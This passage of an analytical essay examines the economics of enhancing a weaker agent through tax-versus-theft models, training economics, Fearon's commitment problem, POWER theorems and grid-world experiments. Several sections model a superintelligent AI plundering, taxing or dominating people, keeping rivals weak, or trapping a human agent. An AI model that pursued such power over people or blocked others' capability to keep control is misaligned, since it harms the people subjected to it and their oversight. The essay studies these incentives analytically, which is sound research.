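An enhancer that receives half of the output stops investing at 25 units. Another small investment would raise output by about twice the amount invested, but the enhancer would only get back what it put in. If its share is 0.3, it stops when another unit of investment would still add more than three units of output.

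The last column shows that a recipient can lose by keeping a larger share. If it bargains the enhancer's share down from 0.5 to 0.3, it gets 70 percent of a much smaller output and ends up with 42 instead of 50.

The two sides could avoid this loss by splitting the cost in the same proportion as the output. If each pays half, the enhancer compares half of the benefit with half of the cost and is willing to support a total investment of 100. It then nets 50 instead of 25, and the recipient still nets 50. But the recipient must come up with 50 units before the enhancement has paid off, and trust the enhancer to provide what they agreed on.

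The rule changes if the enhancer has other uses for its resources. If every unit could return 1.5 units elsewhere, the enhancer should stop investing when tY′(h) = 1.5. With a share of one half, its investment then falls from 25 to about 11. The rule also leaves out any danger from the recipient's growing abilities. Some rulers, fearing this danger, have blocked progress to keep their power.

The assumption that the recipient works equally hard whatever the enhancer takes is unrealistic at high shares. A recipient that kept nothing would have no reason to produce the 200 units in the first row unless the enhancer could force it to. A recipient might also put little effort into learning if it expected the enhancer to take a larger share later. A promise to limit the share would help, but Olson points out that subjects can never fully believe an absolute ruler's promises, because no court can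 enforce them.

### Why a superintelligence might tax instead of steal

The economist Henry Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, applies this reasoning to an AI that is far more capable than people and gives no weight to their welfare. In his running example, the AI wants zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc. He starts with a world where people can protect themselves, then weakens their position in stages.

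At first, governments can still punish the AI. It will buy the zinc rather than steal it if it expects them to punish theft, and it will expect this if theft would harm people more than punishing it would.

Thompson then assumes that the AI is too strong for any government to punish but has equally strong rivals. People can move some of their production into a rival's territory, and if the AI steals everything, they will move it there permanently. A patient AI therefore takes only as much as it can without driving them away.

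Next, he removes the rivals. People have nowhere to go, but they still produce less after losing everything. The AI can steal all they have, or it can tax them, which means taking an amount that leaves them a reason to keep producing. Let S be what it gets from stealing the first time, s what it gets in each later period from people who have cut production, and T what it gets in each period from taxing. (Here s is an amount of zinc and not a share.) The discount factor d, between 0 and 1, is the present value to the AI of one unit received a period from now. Taxing is at least as good as stealing if

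T/(1 − d) ≥ S + ds/(1 − d)

which simplifies to

d(S − s) ≥ S − T

The left side is the discounted value of what the AI loses next period because production has collapsed, and the right side is the extra amount it gets now by stealing.

With S = 100, T = 40 and s = 10, the condition is 90d ≥ 60, so d must be at least 2/3. If d is 0.8, taxing forever is worth 200 and stealing is worth 140. If d is 0.5, taxing is worth 80 and stealing is worth 110, so the AI steals.

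In the last case, the AI can deal with people only once, so it has no reason to protect their future output. It would take any surplus they produced, so they produce only enough to live on. An AI that wants more has to provide its side of the trade first. It will do so if d is at least I/E, where E is what it gains from trade and I is what it gains by ignoring people and doing something else. If E is 40 and I is 30, d must be at least 0.75. A less patient AI, with a lower d, leaves people at subsistence level. Thompson adapted this part of the model from economist Peter Leeson's work on bandits in precolonial Africa.

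Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. He expects an AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. He also warns that researchers who try to make AIs safer by having them care only about the near future may give powerful AIs a reason to plunder.

The argument depends on people continuing to produce something the AI values. Thompson defends this assumption in a footnote by appealing to comparative advantage, but comparative advantage doesn't show that people's output would stay valuable to an AI that could build cheap machines to do the work. Even an immortal AI could heavily discount what people will produce if it expects their output to lose its value. If it discounts each period by 5 percent and thinks there is a 30 percent chance in each period that their output will become worthless to it,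 its effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665, just below the 2/3 needed in the example.

The threat to withhold production also protects only what people have not yet made. Zinc ore is in the ground whether or not people mine it, so an AI that could mine it easily might seize the land.

Thompson suggests that an AI might "have an incentive to nurture humanity", and that even an AI that enslaved people would give them healthcare and education if this maximised what it could extract. But he doesn't model either possibility. S, T and s are fixed in his model, so the AI never chooses whether to spend anything on making people more productive.

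Suppose the AI in the example could pay for education that would make people a quarter more productive from the next period on, raising S, T and s by a quarter. The minimum d for taxing to beat stealing would stay at 2/3, so education would not make the AI more inclined to steal. The tax would rise from 40 to 50, and the additional 10 in every later period would be worth 10d/(1 − d) today. An AI with d = 0.8 would pay up to 40 for the education. One with d = 0.7 would still tax instead of stealing, but would pay only about 23. An AI can therefore be patient enough to prefer taxing to stealing, but not patient enough to pay for much enhancement.

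### Who pays for training

Employers face a similar problem with workers who are free to leave. The economist Arthur Pigou argued in 1912 that firms would train people too little because trained workers could take their skills to other employers. In 1964, Gary Becker divided skills into general ones, which are useful to other employers, and specific ones, which are useful only in the worker's current job.

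In a perfectly competitive labour market, every worker earns what they produce. If training in a general skill raises a worker's output by 30, other firms will offer up to 30 more in wages, and an employer that paid for the training gains nothing because it has to match them. In the investment rule, t and h are both zero. Becker thought workers would pay for such training themselves by accepting low wages while they learned. Securities brokers often do this, working for close to the minimum wage until they qualify. A firm will help pay for skills specific to it, because the worker can't sell them elsewhere and the firm can keep some of the gain.

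In *Beyond Becker*, a survey of research on training, Acemoglu and Pischke (1999) point out that real firms often pay for general skills too. German apprentices follow a set curriculum and take an outside exam, so most of what they learn is useful to other employers. In 1991, an apprentice cost a firm almost 30,000 marks a year on average and produced work worth about 12,000. The estimated net cost depends heavily on how researchers value the apprentice's work and the trainers' time. Under the assumptions most favourable to Becker, the average firm made about 5,000 marks a year on each apprentice, but the largest firms still lost about 7,500.

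In the United States, temporary staffing agencies teach people typing and computer skills free of charge before placing them with an employer. The workers are not obliged to stay with the agency afterwards.

Acemoglu and Pischke explain this by dropping the assumption of perfect competition. Workers find it difficult to change jobs, and other firms may not know how much a worker has learned. Wages then rise less than productivity when workers become more skilled. If f(τ) is a worker's output after τ units of training, w(τ) is the wage and c(τ) is the cost of training, the firm trains the worker until

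c′(τ) = f′(τ) − w′(τ)

A firm gains from training a worker when the training costs less than the part of the resulting increase in output that the firm doesn't have to pay out in wages. If an extra lesson costs 10 and raises output by 30, the firm loses 10 when the wage also rises by 30, but gains 5 when the wage rises by only 15. *The Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training*, by Acemoglu and Pischke, uses the same reasoning to conclude that labor market frictions can turn general skills into specific ones in practice. It adds that workers' difficulty in borrowing money is neither necessary nor sufficient to make firms pay for training.

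To gain from enhancing others, an agent needs a share of the increase in their output, which a fixed payment does not provide, however large. A firm that pays every worker 20 less than they produce makes 20 from each, skilled or unskilled, so underpaying them gives it no reason to train them. It would have a reason if the gap between output and pay grew as workers improved. Similarly, a ruler who demands 50 sacks of grain from a village whatever the harvest has no interest in better farming there once the village can reliably supply them.

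The theory predicts that an enhancer will prefer to teach skills the recipient can use only with its help. An AI might teach someone to supervise its own unusual machines but not teach them mathematics, which would help them anywhere. However, the two kinds of skill can make each other more valuable. Acemoglu and Pischke give the example of an employee whose knowledge of a piece of software is more valuable if they also know exactly what their division is trying to achieve. An enhancer that has already taught specific skills may therefore find it worthwhile to teach general ones too.

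The agent also keeps more of the gain if outsiders can't tell how capable the recipient has become. It therefore has a reason to teach the recipient without offering any way, such as the exam German apprentices take, to prove what they have learned.

The freedom to leave can protect recipients, but it can also reduce investment in them. In Thompson's model, the AI takes less when people can leave. In the earlier example, however, if that freedom lowers the enhancer's share from 0.5 to 0.3, the enhancer cuts its investment from 25 to 9. Rival enhancers could make up for this by competing to offer better education, as long as each kept enough of the benefit. A recipient able to pay for part of its own enhancement would face less of a trade-off between freedom and investment.

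Another problem with paying in advance, Acemoglu and Pischke note, is that a firm can promise training in return for low wages and then give the worker ordinary tasks instead. Courts struggle to judge whether mentoring and advice took place, so in Germany outside bodies and works councils monitor training. A much weaker recipient would have even more trouble judging whether a superintelligence was teaching it well.

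### Better yields without better minds

Olson's rancher has a reason to protect and feed his cattle, but their intelligence is of little use to him. Y measures output, which can rise without enhancing the recipient's mind. An AI that taxes people has a reason to look for the least expensive way to raise their taxable output, which could be better food, safer streets or faster machines.

One writer on an online forum compares people's future relationship with AI to bees' relationship with people. If bees could have worried about humans' growing power 12,000 years ago, they might have expected humans to destroy them. But people benefit from pollination, so they have a reason to help bees flourish. The writer argues that a powerful AI might similarly nurture people because it benefits from them, or thinks it might later. The writer accepts that this might resemble domestication, but doubts that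 domestication has been a catastrophe for pet cats.

The beekeeping analogy supports caring for other minds better than it supports enhancing them. Beekeepers give bees hives, feed them when food is scarce and treat them for parasites. None of this is meant to make bees better at solving problems, and a bee that worked out how to hide its honey would be worth less to the beekeeper.

Domesticated mammals generally have smaller brains for their body size than their wild relatives. Balcarcel and colleagues reported in 2021 that, relative to body size, the brains of domestic cattle were about a quarter smaller than those of aurochs, their extinct wild ancestors. Among domestic cattle, fighting bulls had larger brains than dairy cows. Dairy farmers need animals that produce milk and are easy to handle, and neither requires a large brain.

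Brain size is only a rough guide to ability, and domestication can improve particular skills. Dogs have smaller brains than wolves of similar size, but they are often better at following a pointing finger. Shepherds make money from both their dogs and their sheep. They spend months training a sheepdog because its work consists of understanding signals and anticipating sheep, but they have no reason to train the sheep.

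An enhancer's interest in people's minds would depend on what it wanted from them. If it wanted zinc, and 10 units of resources could raise a miner's output by 40 through better tools or by 30 through education, it would choose the tools. It would choose education if it wanted the miner's judgement about where to dig, and if better judgement added more to its share of the output than any tool the same resources could provide.

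## The danger that an enhanced mind becomes a rival

An enhancer that receives a fixed share of a recipient's output gains whenever the recipient produces more. But a more capable recipient may be able to demand a larger share, which can leave the enhancer with less even though total output has grown.

### A smaller share of a larger total

Suppose an enhancer and a recipient together produce 100 units a year, and the enhancer takes 80 percent because it is in a much stronger position. Enhancement would raise output to 150, but the recipient would then be strong enough to insist on half, leaving the enhancer with 75 units instead of 80.

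| | Output | Enhancer gets | Recipient gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enhancement | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Enhancement | 150 | 75 | 75 |
| Enhancement, with the recipient paying the enhancer 30 a year | 150 | 105 | 45 |

Without the payment, the enhancer loses 5 units a year, so it refuses even if the enhancement costs it nothing. Its share of the 50-unit increase, s, is −5/50, or −0.1.

A yearly payment from the recipient would make the deal worthwhile for both sides. The enhancer ends up better off than before if the payment is above 5, and the recipient does if it is below 55. A payment of 30 leaves each of them 25 better off.

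The commitment problem is that the recipient would owe this payment only after becoming strong enough to refuse it. It can sincerely promise 30 a year, but unless someone can force it to pay, the enhancer has to expect 75.

If the recipient paid in advance, it would not need to make a promise, but it is poor until the enhancement has worked. If the enhancer values a unit received next year at 0.9 of a unit today, losing 5 units every year from next year on is as bad as losing 45 now. The recipient earns only 20 a year. It could borrow the rest, but the lender would then have to collect the debt from a recipient that had become much stronger.

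### Why both sides can want a deal and not get one

The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), studied this problem as a cause of war. Because war is costly, two states should both do better by dividing what they are disputing according to their relative strength. Fearon asks why they sometimes fail to, even when they agree on what that relative strength is.

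In his model, two states divide a benefit worth 1 in every period. One state is rising. Its chance of winning a war is p₁ now and will be p₂ from the next period on. A war costs the declining state c, and the winner keeps the whole benefit permanently. The discount factor, d in Thompson's model, is δ here. Once the rising state is stronger, it will demand as much as the other would give up to avoid a war. The declining state therefore does better by attacking immediately if

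δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Let δ = 0.9, p₁ = 0.2, p₂ = 0.6 and c = 2. The left side is 0.34 and the right side is 0.02, so the declining state attacks. War is worth 6 to it. If it waits, it can get at most the whole benefit now and a fifth of it in each later period, which is worth 2.8. A permanent agreement giving the declining state 65 percent would be worth 6.5 to it and 3.5 to the rising state. The rising state could expect at most 2 from a war, so both would prefer the agreement, but nobody can make the rising state keep it.

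Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it expects no attack. This fear doesn't depend on uncertainty about the rival's motives, because in the model each side knows exactly what the other wants. An enhancer could therefore be certain that a recipient would never harm it and still have a reason to refuse to enhance the recipient.

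In this model, one state grows stronger whatever the other does, but an enhancer can decide whether the recipient grows stronger. Enhancement is closer to another case Fearon discusses, in which states bargain over something that is itself a source of strength. In 1939, Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to help defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they didn't trust him not to use the islands to press for more, and this led to a war that both sides had wanted to avoid. An enhancer is usually safer than Finland was, since a weaker mind can't invade if it is refused. An enhancer also loses much less by refusing than a state loses by fighting, so the commitment problem should prevent enhancement more often than it causes war.

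Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds a common condition behind several such failures. Let M₁ be what the rising side could secure by using its power, M₂ what the other side could secure, and B the total value of everything they have to divide, now and later. Bargaining breaks down if

δM₁(next period) − M₁(now) > B − [M₁(now) + M₂(now)]

A deal fails when power shifts more in one period than the bargaining surplus can make up for. That surplus is what the two sides save by not fighting. An enhancer can therefore tolerate some growth in a recipient's strength if the two gain enough by staying on good terms.

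Other agents may object to the enhancement too. An online essay, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence, and claims a significant risk that other states would attack first. Third parties might likewise attack an enhancer that was about to make a recipient dominant.

### Rulers who blocked progress

Rulers have faced a similar choice, because economic growth gives them more to tax but can also strengthen people who might remove them. In the nineteenth century, the governments of Russia and Austria-Hungary opposed industrialisation. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron wrote that the Austrian state came to see railways as "carriers of the dreaded revolution". Britain's industrial output per person rose from less than three times Russia's in 1800 to almost six times Russia's in 1913.

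In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) describe a "political replacement effect", in which rulers block improvements that would make them easier to replace. In their model, a ruler can adopt, at no cost, a technology that multiplies output by α. The citizens then decide whether to replace him. The cost of replacing him is random and, in units of current output, averages μ if he has adopted the technology and γμ if he has blocked it. A high μ means the ruler is well entrenched, and a γ above 1 means adopting the technology weakens his position.

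Any new ruler would adopt the technology immediately, so the citizens have a reason to get rid of one who blocks it. The ruler stays in power with probability ½ + μ if he adopts and ½ + γμ − (α − 1) if he blocks. If he adopts and survives, he collects α times as much tax. He therefore blocks if

γ > α + 3(α − 1)/(2μ)

provided that both of the expressions for his survival lie between 0 and 1. In the table, α is 1.1 and γ is 3. The last two columns give his chance of survival multiplied by what he would collect, with current revenue as the unit.

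| Entrenchment μ | Survival if he adopts | Survival if he blocks | Value of adopting | Value of blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 55% | 55% | 0.605 | 0.55 |
| 0.15 | 65% | 85% | 0.715 | 0.85 |
| 0.45 | 95% | 100% | 1.045 | 1 |

Acemoglu and Robinson expect rulers to be most likely to block the technology when they are moderately entrenched. The weakest rulers adopt it because blocking it would not make them any safer, and the most entrenched adopt it because they will almost certainly survive anyway.

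"Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective" argues that Britain's landed aristocracy was secure enough to allow industry, even though industry reduced the value of its land. Political elites in the United States faced too much competition to block it. Russia's rulers were able to block industry and had reason to fear it, until their defeat in the Crimean War made backwardness look dangerous too. Rulers have more reason to block change when losing power would also mean losing income, such as rents from feudal estates.

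Acemoglu and Robinson argue that citizens who would gain from the technology cannot credibly promise to compensate the ruler for allowing it, because he would have to collect the compensation after losing power. They also think that rulers mainly fear losing power rather than income, because a group that kept its power could use it to take a share of the gains.

### How far ahead the enhancer is

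If μ stands for the security of an enhancer's lead, the model suggests that an agent far ahead of everyone else could safely teach a weak mind a great deal. An agent that others could overtake at any moment would gain no safety by refusing, so it might as well help. An agent would have the strongest reason to refuse if it had a lead that it could keep by refusing but might lose by helping.

The analogy is weakest when the enhancer has only a small lead over the recipient. In the model, insecure rulers adopt the technology because citizens would otherwise remove them, but a recipient usually can't remove an enhancer for refusing to teach it. Without that pressure, an enhancer with a small lead has good reason to keep its knowledge to itself.

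*Power Consolidation in Groups* (Papazyan, 2024) models a society in which people build up power to improve their chances of winning conflicts over resources. Those chances depend on differences in power, and additional power helps a player most when it is closely matched with its opponent. In one common formula, an agent that is x units of power behind its opponent wins with probability 1/(1 + eˣ). Suppose a recipient starts five units behind its enhancer and gains one unit from each lesson. The first lesson raises its chance of beating the enhancer from about 0.7% to 1.8%, while the fifth raises it from about 27% to 50%.

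| Lessons | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient's chance of winning | 0.7% | 1.8% | 4.7% | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50% |

The first lesson adds about one percentage point to the danger and the fifth adds 23. If every lesson adds the same output, an enhancer that decides one lesson at a time may teach the first few and then stop. The table's figures apply only if the recipient learns nothing beyond what the enhancer teaches. If the recipient can work out the fourth and fifth lessons from the third, the enhancer should have stopped after the second.

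A wide gap in ability makes enhancement safer, but it can leave the stronger agent with little reason to do it. The analogy also weakens here, because an entrenched ruler still wants his subjects' taxes, while a very capable agent may have little use for anything a weak recipient can produce. In the earlier trading example, the gain from working with a partner could shrink to a few seconds of the stronger agent's time.

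### POWER and games with a fixed total

POWER, in capitals, measures how well an agent could do on average across the many goals it might have. Jacob Stavrianos, working with the AI researcher Alex Turner, extended this measure from one agent to several. The extended version takes what everyone else is doing as given and asks how well the agent could do by making its best response:

POWER = average, over possible goals, of the highest expected reward the agent could get

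Stavrianos proves that in a constant-sum game, where the players' rewards always add up to the same amount, the players' POWER adds up to at least that amount. The two totals are equal only when the players are in a Nash equilibrium, where none of them could do better by changing strategy alone.

In a simple game of this kind, two players each show one side of a coin. The first player gets 1 if the coins match, and the second gets 1 if they differ. If both always show heads, the first can get 1 by staying with heads and the second can get 1 by switching to tails, so each has a POWER of 1. The total is 2, although only one can win. If both decide by tossing their coins, neither can average more than 0.5 by playing differently, so the total falls to 1.

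Now suppose both players always show heads, and the first teaches the second to toss its coin instead. Correcting the second player's mistake lowers the first player's POWER from 1 to 0.5, because its opponent is no longer predictable. The second player's POWER stays at 1, since it still faces an opponent that always shows heads.

The effect reverses if the players share a goal. Suppose both get 1 when the coins match. If the second player tosses its coin, the first can average at most 0.5, but if the second learns to always show heads, the first can get 1. Stavrianos suspects, but does not prove, that the players' total POWER is as high as it can be when they all have identical rewards. The coin game suggests that they must also coordinate, because if both toss their coins, neither can do better by changing alone, yet each has a POWER of only 0.5.

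One reader objected that the theorem formalizes an obvious point, that when one player's gain is another's loss, better play by one leaves less for the others. Turner answered that he had at first expected total POWER to be constant in every such game, and the theorem had proved him wrong. But this result offers little guidance to an enhancer, because total output can't increase in a constant-sum game, and that increase is what would make enhancement attractive. Most real cases lie between the two coin games, and researchers have begun to explore some of them by simulating agents in small grid worlds.

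Power isn't always scarce, even among several agents. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* describes friends ordering a pizza who are so willing to defer to one another that any of them could choose the toppings, so each has complete power over the order. If they want different toppings and stop deferring, one friend can get their way only if the others can't prevent it.

The same paper examines when someone who doesn't know an agent's goals could predict that it will seek power. It treats power as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes, and proves that no such measure can both rank every pair of positions and predict what agents will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, an agent can rule out any one outcome and leave the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the chance of any one outcome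 to a half, leaving a sixth for each of the rest. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the first position, where it can be certain of avoiding that outcome, while an agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, where its chance of getting that outcome is a half instead of a third.

This difficulty disappears as an agent approaches absolute power, because an agent that can bring about any outcome can bring about the one it most prefers. The paper concludes that the pursuit of power is most predictable where absolute or nearly absolute power is within reach. It is much less predictable in a world with many powerful agents, where trying to get ahead is risky and rules out other things an agent might want.

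How much an enhancer needs to know about a recipient's goals may depend on how much power the recipient could gain. If the enhancement might let the recipient gain nearly absolute power, the enhancer has reason to worry whatever those goals are. If the recipient would become one capable agent among many, its particular goals matter more. By the same reasoning, an enhancer that is itself close to absolute power has a predictable reason not to create anyone who could stop it.

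### Laws against teaching enslaved people to read

American slaveholders had to weigh the usefulness of literate enslaved people against the danger of losing control of them. An enslaved person who could read and write could keep accounts and handle orders, but could also read abolitionist pamphlets and forge a travel pass. In 1740, after the Stono Rebellion, South Carolina outlawed teaching enslaved people to write. Georgia banned teaching them to read or write in 1829, when copies of an antislavery appeal by David Walker, a free Black man in Boston, reached the South.

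In 1830, North Carolina banned teaching enslaved people to read and write, claiming that this tended to cause dissatisfaction and lead to rebellion. The law made an exception for arithmetic, which was useful to slaveholders and wouldn't help anyone forge a pass.

Frederick Douglass wrote that when he was an enslaved boy in Baltimore, Sophia Auld began teaching him to read. She stopped after her husband told her that learning would make Douglass unmanageable and of no value to his master. Douglass kept learning in secret. In 1836, he wrote passes for himself and several others who planned to escape. That attempt failed, but he escaped two years later.

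A law against teaching enslaved people to read could prevent teaching that individual slaveholders would have found profitable. Suppose an enslaved clerk is worth 50 more to his owner if he can read, but teaching him raises the expected loss from a revolt by 1 for each of 200 slaveholders. The owner gains 49, but the slaveholders as a group lose 150 overall. Enhancers can therefore have reason as a group to prohibit enhancement that would benefit each of them individually. Some owners taught enslaved people to read despite the laws, either for business or so that they could read the Bible.

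Enslaved people wanted freedom, not just a better share of what they produced. Slaveholders counted their victims' escape from injustice as a loss. An enhancer can have a strong incentive to keep others ignorant even when it has no right to do so.

### Selling chips to a rival

Selling AI chips to China earns revenue for US companies but can strengthen a rival. A chip lets a country's developers train and run more capable AI systems, though it doesn't teach anyone. The United States restricted exports of the most powerful chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. The chipmaker Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips for Chinese customers.

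The Trump administration halted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, then agreed that summer to allow them in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the far more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 percent. In January 2026, the Commerce Department replaced its presumption against such sales with case-by-case review. The conditions for approval included testing in the United States and a limit on sales to China relative to domestic sales. The concession did not include Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

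Supporters say the sales fund American research and keep Chinese developers reliant on American technology. Critics answer that a shortage of computing power is one of the main things holding Chinese AI companies back, so each shipment narrows the American lead.

The government's 25 percent share of chip sales partly avoids the commitment problem, because the government collects the money at the time of sale and doesn't have to rely on a promise from a stronger China. But the payment depends on the price of the chips, not on what the buyer achieves with them. Suppose sales of $10 billion bring the government $2.5 billion, and it values its lead in AI at $500 billion. If it counts no other benefits, the payment offsets an increase of only half a percentage point in the probability of losing that lead.

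The relevant risk is the risk the sale adds, compared with what China would do without it. If Chinese companies could soon make equally good chips, the United States would give up revenue by refusing to sell and gain only a short delay. Refusal might even encourage them to develop their own chips sooner. China also has a reason to avoid depending on American chips, though that dependence may reassure the United States. In 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, citing security concerns.

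### What could make enhancement acceptable

An enhancer can limit the danger by enhancing only abilities that add more to output than to the recipient's bargaining power. In the opening example, general enhancement raised output from 100 to 150 but cut the enhancer's share from 80 to 50 percent. Suppose a narrower skill would raise output to 120 and leave the enhancer with 75 percent. The enhancer would get 90, up from 80, so it would agree without needing any promise. The recipient would get 30, which is more than its original 20 but much less than the 75 it would get from general enhancement. Total output would also be 30 units lower than with general enhancement.

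An enhancer could also provide tools or access that it can withdraw if the recipient begins demanding too much. But an ability that the recipient can lose at any moment is not a lasting enhancement in the sense used here, and the recipient might hesitate to build its work around it. Knowledge, such as Douglass's ability to read, is harder to take back.

Small steps can help too. In Powell's version of the bargaining problem, fighting destroys a fraction of the benefits. Suppose that fraction is a fifth, and the benefits are worth 1 in each period, or 10 in total when the discount factor δ is 0.9. If the stronger side has an 80 percent chance of winning, fighting is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 10 = 6.4 to it.

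If the weaker side's chance of winning is about to jump from 20 to 60 percent, it will soon be able to secure 4.8 by force. The stronger side can then get at most all of the benefits now and 5.2 of the total from the next period on. After discounting, peace is worth 5.68 to the stronger side, so it prefers to fight. If the weaker side's chance instead rises to 40 percent and stays there for two periods before reaching 60 percent, the stronger side can keep all of the benefits for three periods. Peace is then worth 6.50, and the stronger side doesn't fight. If the weaker side stays at 40 percent for only one period, peace is worth 6.11 and the stronger side fights. Dividing the change into steps therefore doesn't prevent war if the steps follow one another too quickly.

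Powell also discusses a model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over territory that makes its owner stronger. The states never fight if small concessions change the balance of power only slightly, but they may fight if a small concession changes it a great deal, as giving up a mountain pass might. Learning to improve itself could shift the balance that much in an artificial mind's favor. An enhancer could therefore have a reason to refuse to teach self-improvement, even if it were willing to teach many other useful skills in small steps.

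The recipient of an enhancement can make each step safer by giving something back. Fearon notes that in classical balance-of-power politics, a state that acquired territory was expected to let others make compensating gains. In a contest where only differences in power matter, two minds that each gain one unit are as evenly matched as before. They could take turns sharing abilities, and either could stop if the other failed to reciprocate. This works best if both have something to teach, which is less likely when one of them is far ahead.

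If an outside authority could enforce the payment of 30 in the opening example, neither side would need to hold back. But the authority must still be able to compel the recipient after the enhancement. A court that can collect debts from people may be powerless against a superintelligence. Even a reliable court could therefore support enhancement only up to the point where the recipient could defy the court.

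A recipient that cared about keeping its word would need less enforcement. The states in Fearon's model keep agreements only when it is in their interest, but people sometimes keep promises even when they would benefit from breaking them. An enhancer might choose a recipient with a long record of doing so. That record is less reassuring if the enhancement might change the recipient's goals, as further training of an AI could.

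Finally, refusing may not keep the recipient weak if someone else is willing to help. Suppose the enhancer in the opening example would get 60 a year if a competitor enhanced the recipient and became its main partner. If the probability of this is r, refusing is worth 80 − 20r, while enhancing the recipient is worth 75. The enhancer should help if r is above 0.25, even though it would prefer that nobody did.

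Competition of this kind gives each potential enhancer a reason to act first, but it also gives them all a reason to agree not to act. The United States persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment in 2023, because American controls would have achieved much less if China could buy the same machines from Dutch and Japanese companies. Such agreements are easier to reach when there are few suppliers. A recipient that could learn from hundreds of capable minds would be much harder to hold back.

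## Experiments in which artificial agents can help or weaken each other

In the two coin games, the players either wanted opposite things or shared a goal. Many pairs of agents have unrelated goals. In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and Suo (2022) simulated such pairs on small grids to see whether the agents would still interfere with each other.

### A slow learner and a fast learner

One agent, H, stands for a human, and the other, A, stands for a powerful AI. At each step, each agent moves to a neighbouring cell or stays where it is. Harris and Suo assume that a powerful AI would learn so much faster than people that people would seem to stand still. H therefore learns first, while A moves at random, as though nobody had built the AI yet. They then fix H's behaviour, so that H cannot adapt to A, and let A learn the best response to it.

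An agent's goal gives a random reward, between 0 and 1, to every combination of the two agents' positions. Averaging over many pairs of goals gives each agent's POWER at each combination of positions, s:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from s onwards, and γ is the discount factor, close to 1 for a far-sighted agent and close to 0 for a short-sighted one. The formula excludes R(s), the reward at s itself, because the agent starts there by chance. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step, so an agent that received 0.6 at every later step would have a POWER of 0.6. The formula is the same for both agents, but H keeps acting as it learned to in a world without the trained A, while A responds to H as well as possible.

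On a three-by-three grid, agents with identical goals had equal POWER wherever they were positioned. Both had the most POWER near the centre, where they could reach other cells quickly. H had slightly more POWER with A in the centre and itself in a corner than the other way around (0.921 compared with 0.914), because A was better at pursuing their shared goal.

When the goals were independent, positions that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other. The correlation between the two agents' POWER was about −0.5. Harris and Suo had to give the agents' goals a correlation of about 0.2 before this conflict disappeared.

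The agents could pass through each other on this grid, so neither could block the other. They still interfered because each agent's rewards depended on both agents' positions, so A could change H's rewards just by moving. Some of the conflict therefore comes from how the simulation defines goals.

Harris and Suo then moved the agents to a 31-cell maze and tried a version in which the two agents could not occupy the same cell. The table shows the correlation between the agents' POWER when their goals were independent.

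| Agents | Can share a cell | Cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Physical contact slightly reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents, because both had more options when they were not next to each other. It increased the conflict between far-sighted ones. A had its highest POWER when H was in a dead-end corridor and A was close enough to trap it there. This advantage appeared quite suddenly as γ rose above 0.9, which surprised Harris and Suo.

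The results for each agent give less support than these correlations do to the idea that a strong agent should keep a weak one weak. When the agents could pass through each other, H did worse if A had more options, but A's POWER barely depended on where H was, so A had little to gain from either restricting or helping H. A had a clear reason to restrict H only when it could trap H and was patient enough to benefit.

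Harris and Suo say that their conclusions rest on anecdotal examples, not a systematic investigation, and they published their software so that others could investigate further. Their setting also leaves out most of what could make enhancement worthwhile. The agents can't produce anything together, and H never becomes more capable, since a better position gives it more options only until it moves.

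### Training an assistant to give someone else more influence

Other researchers have made another agent's options the thing an assistant learns to increase. They usually measure those options by empowerment, which is how much an agent's actions can influence its future. The original definition, from 2005, is

empowerment = max I(a; s′ | s)

where s is the current state, a is a sequence of the agent's next actions and s′ is the state those actions lead to. I stands for mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing tells you about another. The maximum is over all the ways the agent might choose its actions.

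Suppose a lift has four buttons, each for a different floor. A passenger's choice determines which of four floors they reach, so their empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. With eight working buttons, it would be 3 bits. If a fault sends the lift to the ground floor whichever button the passenger presses, their empowerment is zero.

An assistant can increase someone's empowerment without knowing what they want, just as a mechanic can repair a lift without asking where anyone is going. But empowerment is a maximum over all the ways a person could act, which is hard to compute. Recent work therefore mostly uses *effective* empowerment, which is based on how the person tends to act. A passenger who always goes to the fourth floor has no effective empowerment, because their choice is completely predictable, even though the lift takes them where they want to go.

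*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that help people write software. Such assistants often write too much, so the programmer accepts a long block of code and then has to fix the part that rests on a wrong guess. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that would write the predictable parts and stop when the programmer had a real decision to make.

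They trained it on existing programs. For each unfinished passage, a language model estimated how probable the rest of the text was, and the assistant learned to produce the longest continuation for which

−log p < η

where p is the estimated probability of the whole continuation and η is a threshold. Suppose the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.93 and 0.4. The first three together have a probability of 0.87, and all four have a probability of 0.35. If the threshold corresponds to a probability of 0.8, the assistant writes three pieces and leaves the fourth to the programmer.

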